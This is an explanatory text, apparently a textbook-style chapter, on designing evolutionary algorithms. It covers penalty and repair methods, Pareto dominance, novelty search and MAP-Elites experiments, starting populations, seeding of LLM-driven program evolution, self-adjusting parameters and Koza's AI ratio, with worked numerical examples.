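| 1.5 | 20 | 21.5 | 22 | C, the best legal load |
| 5 | 20 | 11 | 22 | A, where it is stuck |

The hill climber reaches C only if r is roughly between 1.33 and 2. The user can't know this range without already knowing the solution. An algorithm that sometimes flips two bits at once can jump straight from A to C, but it may take a long time to flip the right pair, as on the Jump functions. The lecture slides *Constraint-Handling* describe the same two dangers. Too high a penalty can lead to a legal but poor solution, and too low a penalty can lead to an illegal one.

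One response is to raise the penalty during the run. In this example, a climber that starts with r = 1 moves to B, and then to C once r passes 1.33. But someone has to decide how fast the penalty rises. According to the slides, the results are sensitive to those settings, and there are no guidelines for choosing them.

Repair makes an illegal candidate legal before scoring it, so no penalty is needed. *Estimate Hitting Time by Hitting Probability for Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) describes a greedy version for the knapsack problem, which removes the objects with the lowest value per unit of weight until the rest fit. In B, the object with the lowest ratio is Q, and removing it produces C.

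Greedy repair doesn't always work this well. If the bag holds 10 and a candidate contains one object of weight 10 and value 20 and another of weight 1 and value 3, greedy repair removes the large object, leaving a value of 3. *A Theoretical Assessment of Solution Quality in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2014) cites experiments in which repair was more efficient than penalties on the knapsack problem. It also proves that an evolutionary algorithm with random repair can't guarantee any fixed share of the best possible value in reasonable time. No method seems to be best for every problem. *Genetic Algorithms for Multiple-Choice Problems* (2010) cites a comparison in which the choice of constraint-handling method depended heavily on the problem, and adds that this is especially true of penalties and repair.

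A third approach changes the comparison between candidates. The 2025 study of the knapsack also gives these rules:

1. If both candidates are legal, keep the one with the higher value.
2. If neither is legal, keep the one with the smaller violation.
3. If only one is legal, keep that one.

With these rules, nobody has to choose a penalty size, and A always beats B. The second rule also helps the search before it finds a legal candidate, since a load 3 units overweight beats one 8 units overweight. But the hill climber in the example still gets stuck at A, as it does with a very high penalty. The rules suit problems where the search can reach good solutions without crossing illegal ones. If the best solutions lie just across a strip of illegal candidates, a moderate penalty or a good repair method may work better.

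### Several goals at once

A solution that meets the constraints is better than one that breaks them, but two goals, such as low cost and punctual delivery, may have no clear order of priority. Suppose a delivery firm is comparing four plans and wants both cost and lateness to be low.

| Plan | Weekly cost (thousands of euros) | Late parcels per week |
|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 50 |
| X | 20 | 35 |
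| Y | 30 | 10 |
| Z | 25 | 40 |

The simplest method is a weighted sum. The firm decides that each late parcel is worth w thousand euros, and the search minimises cost + w × late parcels. W wins if w is below 0.5, and Y wins if it is above. X never wins, because it beats W only if w is above 0.67 and beats Y only if w is below 0.4. Yet X may be what the firm needs if it can spend 22,000 euros a week and finds 50 late parcels unacceptable.

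Pareto dominance compares candidates without using weights. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. X dominates Z because it is cheaper and has fewer late parcels. None of W, X and Y dominates another, so they form the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. An algorithm that selects by dominance can return all three, and the firm can choose after seeing how much an improvement on one goal worsens the other.

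Choosing a solution from the Pareto front is easier than setting a weight in advance, especially for someone who doesn't yet know which compromises are possible. But a delivery firm that solves nearly the same problem every morning probably knows how much weight to give a late parcel, and has little reason to compute the whole front each time. If nobody is available to choose, the program needs weights or some other rule.

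Dominance also becomes less useful as the number of goals grows. If two candidates have independent random scores on m goals, the chance that one dominates the other is 2^(1−m). This is 50% for two goals, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. With ten goals, almost every candidate in a random population is on the front, so selection can rarely use dominance to choose between them. Common algorithms such as NSGA-II then favour candidates in thinly populated parts of the front. This spreads the population out, but it doesn't take into account which compromises the user would like.

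Dominance also leaves people to decide which goals to include. If the firm leaves out its drivers' working hours, those hours have no effect on how the search compares solutions, just as if they had a weight of zero in a weighted sum.

### When higher scores lead away from the solution

A score can rise smoothly and still lead a search away from the best solution. For example, suppose a five-bit string scores 4 minus its number of ones, except that 11111, the best string, scores 5. From any string with fewer than four ones, every single-bit flip that raises the score moves further from 11111, so a search that follows these flips ends at 00000.

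Researchers call such problems deceptive. David Goldberg's original definition concerned building blocks that score well separately but don't combine into the best solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use the term more loosely for any problem where a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't reach the goal in reasonable time. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To escape, you first have to push your fingers together, which seems to take you further from the goal.

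One remedy is to train the population on a series of easier tasks, each with its own score. This can work, but the designer has to know which intermediate steps lead to the goal. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley argue that this problem gets worse as goals become more ambitious, because the score then contains less information about how to reach them.

Their alternative, novelty search, rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. It works like this:

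1. The program runs each candidate and records its behaviour in a form that a person has chosen, such as the place where a robot stops.
2. It finds the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries. The candidate's novelty is its average distance from them.
3. It adds the candidate to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.
4. It selects the most novel candidates as parents and repeats the cycle until some candidate meets the goal.

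In symbols, the novelty of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)) / k

where μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours. With k = 2, a robot that stops at distances 3 and 5 from its nearest neighbours has a novelty of 4. A robot in a crowded corner, at distances 0.2 and 0.4, has a novelty of 0.3. The goal plays no part in this calculation, and the program checks it only to decide when to stop.

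### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors for the distance to nearby walls and the direction of the goal. Every version of the experiment evolved these networks with NEAT, a method that starts with simple networks and gradually adds neurons and connections, and only the reward differed. Fitness-based search rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal, measured by straight-line distance. Novelty search rewarded them for stopping in new places, and a control version assigned fitness at random. Each run had up to 250,000 evaluations.

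| Reward | Medium maze: runs solved | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, while fitness-based search needed 56,334. The hard maze has dead ends close to the goal, and a robot has to go through areas with much lower scores to find the real route. Fitness-based search kept returning to the dead ends and did no better than random selection. Novelty search soon stops rewarding a dead end because many robots have already stopped there.

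The result depends partly on the fitness function. A designer with a map of the maze could measure distance along the corridors instead of through the walls, which would remove most of the deception. Other scores based on the goal might therefore work here, but the experiment shows that a score most people would consider sensible can be no better than a random one. This is a serious concern because for many real problems nobody has the equivalent of a map.

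*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) found a similar pattern when it tested several methods on an even more deceptive maze, with 100 runs each. Search for the goal never solved the maze, novelty search solved it 48 times, and surprise search, which rewards behaviour that departs from a prediction based on earlier generations, solved it 67 times. Novelty search has also helped outside mazes. When Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for robots evolved to walk far.

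### Somebody has to define novelty

The main objection to calling this a search without a goal is that a person decides which differences count. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley recorded where each robot stopped because they knew the robots had to reach a certain place. If they had instead recorded how often each robot turned left, the search would have produced robots whose number of left turns varied widely, and perhaps none that reached the goal.

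To test how much this choice matters, they changed it so that, in one version, two robots counted as the same if both stopped at the same distance from the goal, even on opposite sides of the maze. This hid useful discoveries, since a robot on the right route could look identical to one in a dead end. Novelty search then solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

Other changes did little harm. Recording 200 positions along each robot's path instead of one made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into a grid of 16 squares and treating all robots in the same square as identical raised the average from 35,109 evaluations in the successful original runs to 117,107, but novelty search still solved the maze consistently. The definition of novelty can therefore be quite rough, as long as it doesn't merge behaviours that lead in different directions.

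A more basic difficulty is that there may be endless ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could wander into empty space and stop somewhere new every time. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and fitness-based search solved it in 2. The walls had limited what a robot could do, which is otherwise part of the designer's job. Novelty search also isn't designed to improve a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggest using it to find a rough solution and an ordinary fitness function to refine it, or rewarding both novelty and fitness throughout the run.

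### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites rewards both in a different way, by keeping the best candidate of each kind. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the algorithm. The user chooses a fitness function and also a few features that make candidates interesting to compare, such as a robot's height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid, in which one cell might hold tall, light robots and another short, heavy ones. The search then proceeds as follows:

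1. The program generates random candidates, measures their fitness and features, and keeps the best one in each cell.
2. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a changed copy of the candidate there.
3. It measures the copy's fitness and features to find the cell where it belongs.
4. It stores the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy is fitter than the candidate already there. Otherwise it discards the copy, and it returns to step 2 until it meets the stopping rule.

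A tall robot never has to compete with a short one, so a slow but unusual design can survive long enough to lead to something better. The user gets a map of what is possible and can see, for instance, how much speed a robot loses with each extra kilogram.

This is particularly useful when a person can't say how much of something they want. Earlier researchers had evolved soft robots from four materials, one of them stiff like bone, and were disappointed that the search rarely used the bone. They could have rewarded its use, but too large a reward would have filled the robots with bone, and they had no way of knowing how large to make it. Mouret and Clune propose making the amount of bone a feature of the grid, so that the search looks for the fastest robot at every level of bone and the researchers don't need to set a reward for it.

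MAP-Elites can also find a better single solution than a search for the highest score. Mouret and Clune compared it with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling and a variant of novelty search, running each 20 times. The task was to evolve neural networks that recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina, and the features were a network's connection cost and how far it divides into separate modules. MAP-Elites filled more of the grid and found the best individual networks. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestors of some successful networks and found that these often came from distant parts of the grid. They call the paper a preliminary draft and plan to redo its experiments, so the exact figures are provisional.

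*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) gives firmer evidence, in the form of a proof. It compares MAP-Elites with an algorithm that keeps a population of the same size but always discards the lowest scorer. One problem is to choose at most k items when each extra item adds less than the one before, as with sensors whose ranges overlap. When MAP-Elites uses the number of chosen items as its feature, it is certain to reach at least 63% of the best possible value in an expected time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The other algorithm needs exponential time on some instances to reach even about half. MAP-Elites keeps a good set of every size, so it can build a good set of five items from a good set of four.

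The number of items is an excellent feature for this problem, and the researchers chose it because they understood the problem's structure. Qian and colleagues also cite a proof that MAP-Elites can solve the knapsack problem efficiently when its weights or values aren't too large, but that proof also relies on carefully designed features. A user with less insight might choose features that have little to do with what makes the problem difficult. Adding more features to be safe quickly increases the number of evaluations needed. Six features with ten ranges each make a million cells, and at one minute per evaluation, visiting each cell once would take almost two years on one machine.

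The same design decision arises when the candidates are programs. *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, an overview of the field, lists AlphaEvolve among the systems that use MAP-Elites. The designer of such an archive might group programs by length or running time. Grouping by length keeps a short, slow program that a longer, faster one would otherwise replace, while grouping by running time keeps it only if no other program in its running-time range scores higher.

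## How much does the starting population matter?

Even a good fitness function can only rank the candidates that the search produces, and the first candidates are the starting population. When evaluations are scarce, a better starting population can greatly improve the final result. This advantage often fades over long runs, and a starting population with too little variety can lead to worse results than a random one.

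### Ways to fill the first generation

The usual method is to draw every candidate at random. For bit strings, this amounts to tossing a coin for each position. Antipov and colleagues recommend this for new, poorly understood problems, because a mistaken idea about the problem then can't bias the starting population.

Random candidates tend to cluster in some places and leave gaps in others. Latin hypercube sampling spreads candidates more evenly. To place ten candidates, the program divides the range of each variable into ten equal slices and puts exactly one candidate in each slice. If the angle of a fan blade can lie between 0 and 50 degrees, one candidate gets an angle below 5, another an angle between 5 and 10, and so on. The program does the same for the blade's thickness, but shuffles the slices so that thickness doesn't rise in step with angle. This covers each variable well on its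 own, but not their combinations. Six variables have a million combinations of slices, and ten candidates can occupy only ten of them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Population Initialization Method via Adaptive Experience Transfer*, argue that wide coverage can waste evaluations when few are available, because it scatters the search too thinly.

Opposition-based initialisation scores random candidates together with their opposites and keeps the better ones. For a variable between a and b, the opposite of x is a + b − x, so if a + b is 50 degrees, a blade angle of 10 degrees becomes 40. To get the opposite of a bit string, the program flips every bit. On OneMax with 100 bits, a random string has 50 ones on average, and the better of a string and its opposite has about 54. But the better of two independent random strings has about 53, so using opposites adds only about one more.

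The method assumes that the opposite of a bad candidate is likely to be good, which isn't always true. In the max-cut problem, the goal is to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. In the basic form of the problem, a candidate's opposite is the same split with the groups swapped, so both always have the same score and evaluating the opposite is wasted effort.

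A learned start draws on earlier problems. Wang and colleagues took 27 problems of three kinds (OneMax, knapsack and max-cut), sampled many candidates for each, and trained one neural network per problem to predict their scores. Their program then prepares a population for a new problem in four steps:

1. It scores 64 random candidates on the new problem.
2. It compares these scores with the predictions of all 27 networks, and a further network uses the comparison to choose the 12 most suitable.
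3. It retrains part of each chosen network, so that good solutions to the old problem become promising candidates for the new one.
4. It scores four candidates from each of the 12 networks and another 20 made by combining candidates it already has. The best 20 overall form the starting population.

This costs 132 evaluations, and it assumes that the new problem has something useful in common with the old ones.

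Seeding makes the strongest assumption, that a known solution lies near a better one. The seed may be an expert's guess, the result of a quick hill climb, or an earlier answer to nearly the same problem. An earlier answer can score badly even when it is close to a good solution. Suppose the capacity of a knapsack falls from 10 to 9, and the best load for the old capacity weighs 10. If the fitness function scores overweight loads 0, selection will probably discard this load, although swapping a single object might repair it.

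### How many candidates are enough?

Crossover can't supply a bit value that no candidate has, so the starting population should be large enough to contain both values at every position.

In a population of N random bit strings, each string after the first matches it at a given position with probability 1/2, so all N agree there with probability 2^(1−N). For strings of 100 bits, all N agree at an average of about 0.2 positions when N = 10, and 0.0002 when N = 20. On average, the shared value is wrong at half of these positions.

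Bashir (2011), in *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization*, gives the corresponding formula for a whole string. The probability that both values are present at all l positions is

P = (1 − 2^(1−N))^l

If strings are 200 bits long, a random starting population of 19 has at least a 99.9% chance of including both a 0 and a 1 at every position. Doubling the length of the strings means only one more string is needed. This helps explain how a genetic algorithm can succeed with a surprisingly small population.

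These numbers are minimums, because a value present at the start can still disappear, as the 1 at bit 4 nearly did in the four-string OneMax example. Encodings with more than two values per position need more candidates. With ten possible values per position and 20 random candidates, each value has a 12% chance (0.9^20) of being missing from a given position, so each position lacks 1.2 of its ten values on average. Bashir cites experiments by Kenneth De Jong in which populations of 50 to 100 worked well on a wide range of problems with binary strings, but calls the best size an open question.

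A larger population has a drawback too, since it allows fewer generations for the same number of evaluations. With 800 evaluations, a population of 20 can run for 40 generations, but a population of 200 can run for only four. Mutation makes small populations less risky because it can bring back a missing value. For example, the (1+1) EA solves OneMax with a population of one.

### How much time a good start saves

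Suppose we want to solve OneMax with n = 10,000 bits. A random string has about 5,000 zeros. Someone supplies a string with only 100 zeros (√n), so 99% of its bits are already right.

Antipov and colleagues report that starting √n bits from the optimum only halves the leading term of the (1+1) EA's expected running time, e·n·ln n. Here, that term falls from about 250,000 evaluations to about 125,000. The good start skips 4,900 of the 5,000 improvements, but those are the quickest to find. The expected wait for an improvement is only about 5 evaluations when 5,000 zeros remain, compared with 27,000 when one remains.

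The self-adjusting (1+(λ,λ)) GA, which uses crossover to repair damaged children, benefits much more from a good start. When d zeros are left, each improvement takes on the order of √(n/d) evaluations, so with n = 10,000 even the last zero takes only about 100, ignoring constant factors. Antipov and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs O(√(nD)) evaluations when it starts D bits from the optimum. √(nD) is 1,000 for a start with D = 100 and about 7,000 for a random start with D = 5,000. The good start therefore reduces this bound by a factor of about seven instead of two.

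The figures of 1,000 and 7,000 omit constants, so they show how the time grows and aren't predictions of the number of evaluations. Antipov and colleagues also ran the algorithms on strings of up to about four million bits. The constants were moderate, and the self-adjusting version clearly performed best in all cases.

Adding a seed can also change which settings are best. According to the analysis, a λ that stays fixed during the run should be about √(n ln(D)/D), which is 4 for the random start and 21 for the good one. A user who adds the seed but leaves λ at 4 loses some of the benefit. On a real problem nobody knows D, so the user can't calculate λ this way, but the self-adjusting version avoids this difficulty.

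OneMax is a favourable case for seeding because a high-scoring string is always close to the optimum. On a problem with many local optima, a seed may score well and still be far from any better solution.

### Why experiments disagree

Elshani and Pireva Nuçi (2021), in *Constructing a Personalized Learning Path Using Genetic Algorithms Approach*, found almost no lasting benefit from seeding the starting population when they used a genetic algorithm to find a good order for 13 topics in a Java course. They compared random starts with seeds from hill climbing and from simulated annealing, a similar method that sometimes accepts a worse candidate.

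Two studies from 2025 found gains. Wang and colleagues tested their learned starting populations with a simple genetic algorithm and a stronger one. Zhang, Antunes and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Starts*, combined opposition with a method that places candidates in empty regions of the search space. They tested this with differential evolution and grey wolf optimisation, which also improve a population but aren't genetic algorithms.

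| Problems | Budget | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 13 topics | 150 generations | Random, hill-climbed and annealed starts | Average best score 39.9, 41.0 and 41.7 at first, then 44.6, 44.7 and 44.5 at the end |
| 72 problems with 40 to 100 bits, simple genetic algorithm | 800 evaluations | Learned and random starts, 30 runs each | Learned start significantly better on 69 problems and worse on 1 |
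| The same 72 problems, stronger genetic algorithm | 800 evaluations | Learned and random starts, 30 runs each | Learned start significantly better on 34 problems and worse on 4 |
| 24 functions with 2 to 40 variables, grey wolf optimisation | Benchmark's default | Combined method and random starts, 10 runs each | 21 ranking points against 19 with 2 variables, and 29 against 15 with 40 variables |

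The length of the run explains much of the disagreement. In the course-ordering experiment, annealed starts were 1.7 points ahead of random ones in the first generation, averaged over the four combinations of selection and crossover. After 150 generations, all three kinds of start were within 0.25 points of each other, and random starts had produced both the best and the worst final order. The selection rule mattered more, with tournaments ending almost a full point ahead of the roulette wheel. Elshani and Pireva Nuçi give only one result for each combination, so the small differences at the end could easily be chance. They also compare the methods by generation, which favours the seeds because it ignores the evaluations needed to prepare them, yet the seeds still made little difference to the final results.

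Wang and colleagues stopped after 800 evaluations, which gave a random start little time to catch up. When they extended the budget to 1,600, the lead of the learned starts gradually narrowed. They counted the 132 evaluations needed to prepare each population, but not the sampling behind the 27 networks. Preparing a population also takes three to four minutes of computing. That is enough time for about 200 more evaluations, a quarter of the original budget, if each takes a second, but it hardly matters if each takes an hour.

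The simple genetic algorithm has a mutation rate of 0.001. If this is the chance per bit, mutation changes fewer than one in ten children on a 100-bit problem, so the algorithm depends heavily on the candidates in its first population. The stronger algorithm adds two new random candidates in every generation, which is probably part of the reason it gains less from a learned start.

The learned starts also worked on kinds of problem the networks had never seen. With the simple algorithm, they were significantly better than random starts on all 24 problems about food contamination and social influence, and on 9 of 12 about compiler settings. This is good evidence that the method doesn't just reproduce old solutions. But these counts don't show how large the improvements were, and a statistically significant improvement can be small.

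The same caution applies to the results of Zhang and colleagues. In each of ten runs, they gave 3 points to the best of three methods and 1 to the worst, so a score of 29 out of 30 means their method almost always came first. They describe its lead as mostly small. The lead was clearest with 40 variables, where a random population leaves much more of the search space empty.

### How good seeds can harm the search

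A seed from a hill climber may be a local optimum that is very hard to leave. Antipov and colleagues point out that a random population might more easily produce the variety needed to reach the best solution.

Adding random candidates alongside the seed doesn't necessarily solve this. If 99 random strings score about 50 and the seed scores 80, then with tournaments of two, the seed would take over most of the population within about eight generations. The random strings would have little time to gain 30 points before selection removed most of them.

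Filling the whole population with variations on one seed is riskier still. If the program makes 20 copies of a 100-bit seed and flips each bit with probability 1%, a given position stays the same in all 20 copies with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. About 82 of the 100 positions will therefore have only one value in the population, whereas 20 random strings would almost certainly have no such positions.

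Selecting the starting population for quality can cause the same problem, even without a seed. Zhang and colleagues generate 300 candidates and keep the best 100. They suspect this traps the search, because the best candidates may come from only a few regions. They suggest grouping each random candidate with its opposite and a candidate from an empty region, then keeping the best of each group.

How much variety to keep depends on how many evaluations the user can run. Wang and colleagues compared versions of their method that aimed only for the best possible candidate with versions that also rewarded variety. Aiming only for the best candidate worked better between 300 and 1,000 evaluations, but they report that rewarding variety may be better beyond about 1,200. A user with time for a long run therefore has less reason to fill the population with the highest scorers available.

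### Islands, niching and restarts

Premature convergence can also happen after a random start. Splitting the population into islands is one of several ways to delay it, because a strong candidate can fill only its own island until the next migration. *RankEvolve* (Nian, Park and colleagues, 2026) used three islands to evolve programs that rank search results. Every 20 iterations, the top 15% of programs on each island migrated to neighbouring islands, and a program could migrate only once. Migration has to be frequent enough for islands to benefit from each other's discoveries, but not so frequent that they behave like one large population.

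Islands can also keep different seeds apart. *TurboEvolve* (2026) describes a system that groups seed programs by similarity and spreads them across its islands, with some mixing between groups. This preserves different approaches that would otherwise compete from the first iteration.

Niching reduces the advantage of candidates that are similar to many others. In a common version, fitness sharing, the program divides a candidate's score by the number of candidates near it, including itself. Suppose eight candidates are on a peak worth 10 points and two are on a peak worth 6. The first eight get 1.25 points each and the other two get 3. Selection favours the lower peak until there are about six candidates on the higher peak and four on the lower one. The user has to choose the radius within which candidates count as near. If the radius covers both peaks, the program divides every score by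 ten, and sharing no longer favours the lower peak.

In *HarnessTTT*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) use a simpler safeguard when they evolve the instructions and tools that guide a language model. After the first round, half of the new proposals start from the best version so far and half from a runner-up, preferably one that scores within 2% of the top and contains a new component. A useful component can therefore survive another round even if the version containing it didn't win.

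Restarting means abandoning a stalled run and beginning again with a new population. If one run in five finds the best solution, ten independent runs find it at least once with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. But ten full runs take ten times as much computation as one, and splitting a fixed amount of computation among them may leave each run too short to succeed. Restarts also help little if every run begins with the same dominant seed, because most will probably end at the same local optimum.

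### The initial program in language-model-driven evolution

A language-model-driven search often starts from a single program, so its starting population has no variety. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, AlphaEvolve typically starts from a naive, unoptimised solution. The structure of this first program affects which improvements are easy to make.

The kissing-number problem, for example, asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 6 for circles on a plane and 12 for spheres in ordinary space, but in most higher dimensions mathematicians know only upper and lower limits. The obvious initial program returns a list of points, one for the centre of each sphere, and the language model tries to extend the list. Bäuerle and colleagues report that experts got better results by instead evolving a time-limited search procedure and updating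 its starting points along with it.

A likely reason is that fitting one more sphere into a tight arrangement means moving many others by small, exact amounts. A language model can't easily do this by editing coordinates, but a search procedure can try thousands of adjustments in one evaluation. It can also start each stage from the best points found so far. The advice comes from the experts' experience, and Bäuerle and colleagues give no controlled comparison to show how large the benefit is.

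Nian and colleagues did test the structure of the initial program. They started with BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by how often they contain a query's words, giving rare words more weight. They wrote it in three ways that gave the language model different amounts of freedom to reorganise the code, and ran each search for 200 steps. The score mainly measures how many of the relevant documents appear in the first 100 results.

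| Initial program | Score on the 12 datasets used in the search | Score on 16 held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 before evolution | 40.30 | 49.77 |
| Constrained | 42.87 | 50.47 |
| Composable | 43.31 | 51.33 |
| Freeform | 44.35 | 51.20 |

The freeform version gained 4.05 points on the datasets used in the search, compared with 2.57 for the constrained one. The constrained search found its best program at step 115 of 200. On the held-out datasets, both less restricted versions gained about twice as much as the constrained one. The difference between those two is too small to rank them, especially as each figure describes only the best program. But the experiment suggests that an initial program's score is an incomplete guide to its value, since the same formula led to different results depending on how the researchers had organised the code.

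Nian and colleagues also evolved a second ranking formula, query likelihood. On the held-out part of BEIR, a collection of search tests, BM25 found 70.95% of the relevant documents before evolution and query likelihood found 68.72%. Afterwards they found 72.43% and 70.22%, so the gap hardly changed. On another collection, BRIGHT, query likelihood began slightly ahead and finished more than a point behind, so a better initial program doesn't always keep its lead. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because BM25 had 300 steps and query likelihood had 200. Some of the starting structure can survive almost 200 steps of editing, since the evolved query-likelihood program still added up separate contributions, as the original formula does, while the evolved BM25 multiplied a series of factors.

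*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares evolution from fixed initial programs with evolution from scratch and with prompting alone. The task was to write software that divides a mobile network's capacity between services. Each method had ten runs with 64 proposals from the same language model. Prompting alone gained little after the first few proposals, while the evolutionary versions kept improving. The 64 proposals don't include the work of producing the initial programs, which also counts when judging whether seeding saves effort, unless the user already has such a program.

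Seed programs from other people need more caution than borrowed bit strings, because the search will run them. *TurboEvolve* warns that an untrusted seed may contain a backdoor, which the search could copy into the seed's descendants or even refine. It recommends checking where seeds come from, scanning them for security problems and running them in isolation, with human review where safety is critical.

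## How far can a genetic algorithm run without a person?

Once it has a starting population, a genetic algorithm can run unattended if a program can score the candidates, vary them and determine when to stop. Koza and Poli write in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* that people usually don't intervene during a run of genetic programming, except perhaps to decide when to end it.

Variation is the easiest part to automate, because flipping bits or swapping parts requires no knowledge of the problem. Genetic programming stores each program as a tree and exchanges whole branches, so the offspring are always valid programs. Koza and Poli also use a form of division that returns 1 when a program divides by zero, so nobody has to remove crashed candidates by hand.

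It is easy to program a genetic algorithm to stop, but hard to make it stop at the right time. On most real problems nobody knows the best possible score, so the program stops when it has used up its budget or gone a long time without improvement. The second rule can end a run too early. When the (1+1) EA has one zero left in a 100-bit OneMax string, it needs about 270 evaluations on average to correct it. A rule that stops the run after 100 evaluations without progress would end it before that correction about 69% of the time.

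A genetic algorithm needs a trustworthy automatic score to run without a person, and this is the condition that most often fails. The encryption project that used AlphaEvolve came unusually close to meeting it. Gorantala and colleagues timed whole operations on the actual chips, because a faster part doesn't always make the whole faster. To check correctness in one encryption scheme, their evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate's code, decrypted the results and compared them with the known answers. For the other scheme, it used a hidden set of inputs and expected outputs. A programmer still reviewed the winning code. Most goals are harder to check than this. A timetable, for example, has no known right answer to compare it with.

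### Settings the algorithm can adjust itself

A run also depends on settings such as the mutation rate and the population size, and the best values often change as the search progresses. Adjusting them during the run is called parameter control.

In the (1+(λ,λ)) GA, which uses crossover to repair damaged children, a single number, λ, controls both mutation and crossover. If x is the current string and y is the best child, the one-fifth rule updates λ after every iteration:

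λ ← λ / A⁴ if f(y) > f(x)

λ ← A · λ otherwise

Here A is a constant greater than 1. With A = 1.5, four failures multiply λ by about 5.06 and one success divides it by the same factor. If improvements come more often than one time in five, λ falls and the algorithm saves evaluations. If they come less often, λ rises and the algorithm makes more copies with larger changes.

Ingo Rechenberg's original one-fifth rule, for evolution strategies, does the opposite. It makes mutations larger when more than one in five succeed and smaller when fewer do, because small steps succeed more often near an optimum. So the designer still has to decide how the algorithm should respond to a low success rate.

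The rule provably speeds up OneMax, where a nearby improvement always exists. At a local optimum, the algorithm may find no improvement that would lower λ again. Starting from λ = 10 with A = 1.5, ten failures in a row raise λ to about 577, and the next iteration takes more than 1,100 evaluations. This is probably partly why the rule did badly on MAX-3SAT until researchers capped λ. Antipov and colleagues give the cap as 2 ln(n + 1), which is about 14 for a string of 1,000 bits.

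Self-adaptation makes the mutation rate part of each candidate. The program first changes the rate at random and then uses the new rate to mutate the rest of the candidate. A rate that produces good offspring spreads along with them. In evolution strategies, a common update is

σ′ = σ · e^(τz)

where σ is the parent's mutation size, z is a random number from a standard normal distribution, and τ controls how quickly the sizes change.

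A low mutation rate can spread simply because it does little damage. Suppose a 100-bit candidate is at a local optimum. A rate of 0.1% per bit leaves about 90% of its copies unchanged, compared with only 0.6% at a rate of 5%. Almost every change lowers the score, so selection favours the low rate just when the search needs larger changes to escape.

A third method draws the setting at random in every iteration and ignores how the run is going. In the version that Antipov and colleagues describe, λ follows a heavy-tailed distribution:

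Pr[λ = i] = C · i^(−β), for i = 1, 2, …, u

The constant C makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 2.5 and u = 100, λ is 1 about 75% of the time and at least 10 about once in 60 iterations. The algorithm therefore makes mostly small changes but regularly tries large ones. Repeated failures can't increase λ, and this version was efficient on MAX-3SAT without an additional cap. On OneMax it is only slightly slower than the one-fifth rule if β is 2 or slightly more.

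Antipov and colleagues call the one-fifth and heavy-tailed versions parameterless, but they mean that the remaining settings matter less or have reasonable default values.

| Method | How the setting changes | What a person still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth rule | Rises or falls with the success rate | A, the target success rate and any cap |
| Self-adaptation | Mutates and spreads with each candidate | Starting rates, τ and any limits |
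| Heavy-tailed draws | Varies at random | β and the upper limit u |

The one-fifth rule fails badly if the target success rate or A is too large. None of the three methods chooses the encoding or the fitness function. The first two also use the fitness scores to adjust the settings, so misleading scores will also lead to poor settings.

### Can we measure how much the machine contributes?

Koza and Poli's tutorial lists five preparatory steps for a person to complete before a run of genetic programming. The person has to specify the inputs and constants that programs may use, the functions they may combine, the fitness measure, the settings for the run, and a rule for stopping and choosing the result. For a robot that mops a floor, someone has to tell the system that the robot can move, turn and swish its mop. These steps suggest that genetic programming needs more human guidance than Popular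 Science's *John Koza Has Built an Invention Machine* (2006) claims. The article credits John Koza with inventing genetic programming and says that it can solve complex engineering problems "with virtually no human guidance".

Koza proposed the AI ratio, which divides what an automated method delivers by the amount of intelligence that people supply when they apply it to a particular problem. His *Human-competitive machine intelligence by means of genetic programming* (2000) lists "high A/I ratio" among its keywords. In a later article, *Routine high-return human-competitive machine learning*, he claims that genetic programming now routinely delivers a high return by this measure.

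Neither the numerator nor the denominator of the ratio has a natural unit. For the numerator, Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, offers eight criteria, such as being patentable, being publishable as new science, or succeeding in a competition against people. A result that meets any one of them qualifies as competitive with human work. He lists 76 such results. One is a rediscovery of a filter circuit patented in 1917, another is a set of controller-tuning rules that received a new patent in 2005, and a third is a soccer program that finished mid-table against 34 programs written by people. Each counts as one result, although they can hardly be equally valuable. The list also contains only successes, so it can't be used to estimate how often a typical run succeeds.

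Working hours make human effort easier to count, but the result depends on how we divide the hours among problems. Koza and Poli point out that once someone has chosen the components for designing circuits, the same set works for amplifiers, filters and many other circuits. Suppose the first circuit takes 210 hours of human work, including 200 to set up the system, and each later circuit takes 10. Ten circuits then take 300 hours, an average of 30 each, which is a seventh of the time for the first circuit even though the algorithm is the same. Counting hours also leaves out the knowledge built into existing tools, such as a circuit simulator that other people spent years developing.

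The ratio also ignores how much computing was used. Koza reports that the results became more substantial as computer time increased about 100,000-fold, in five roughly tenfold steps. A higher ratio may therefore be due to more computing power.

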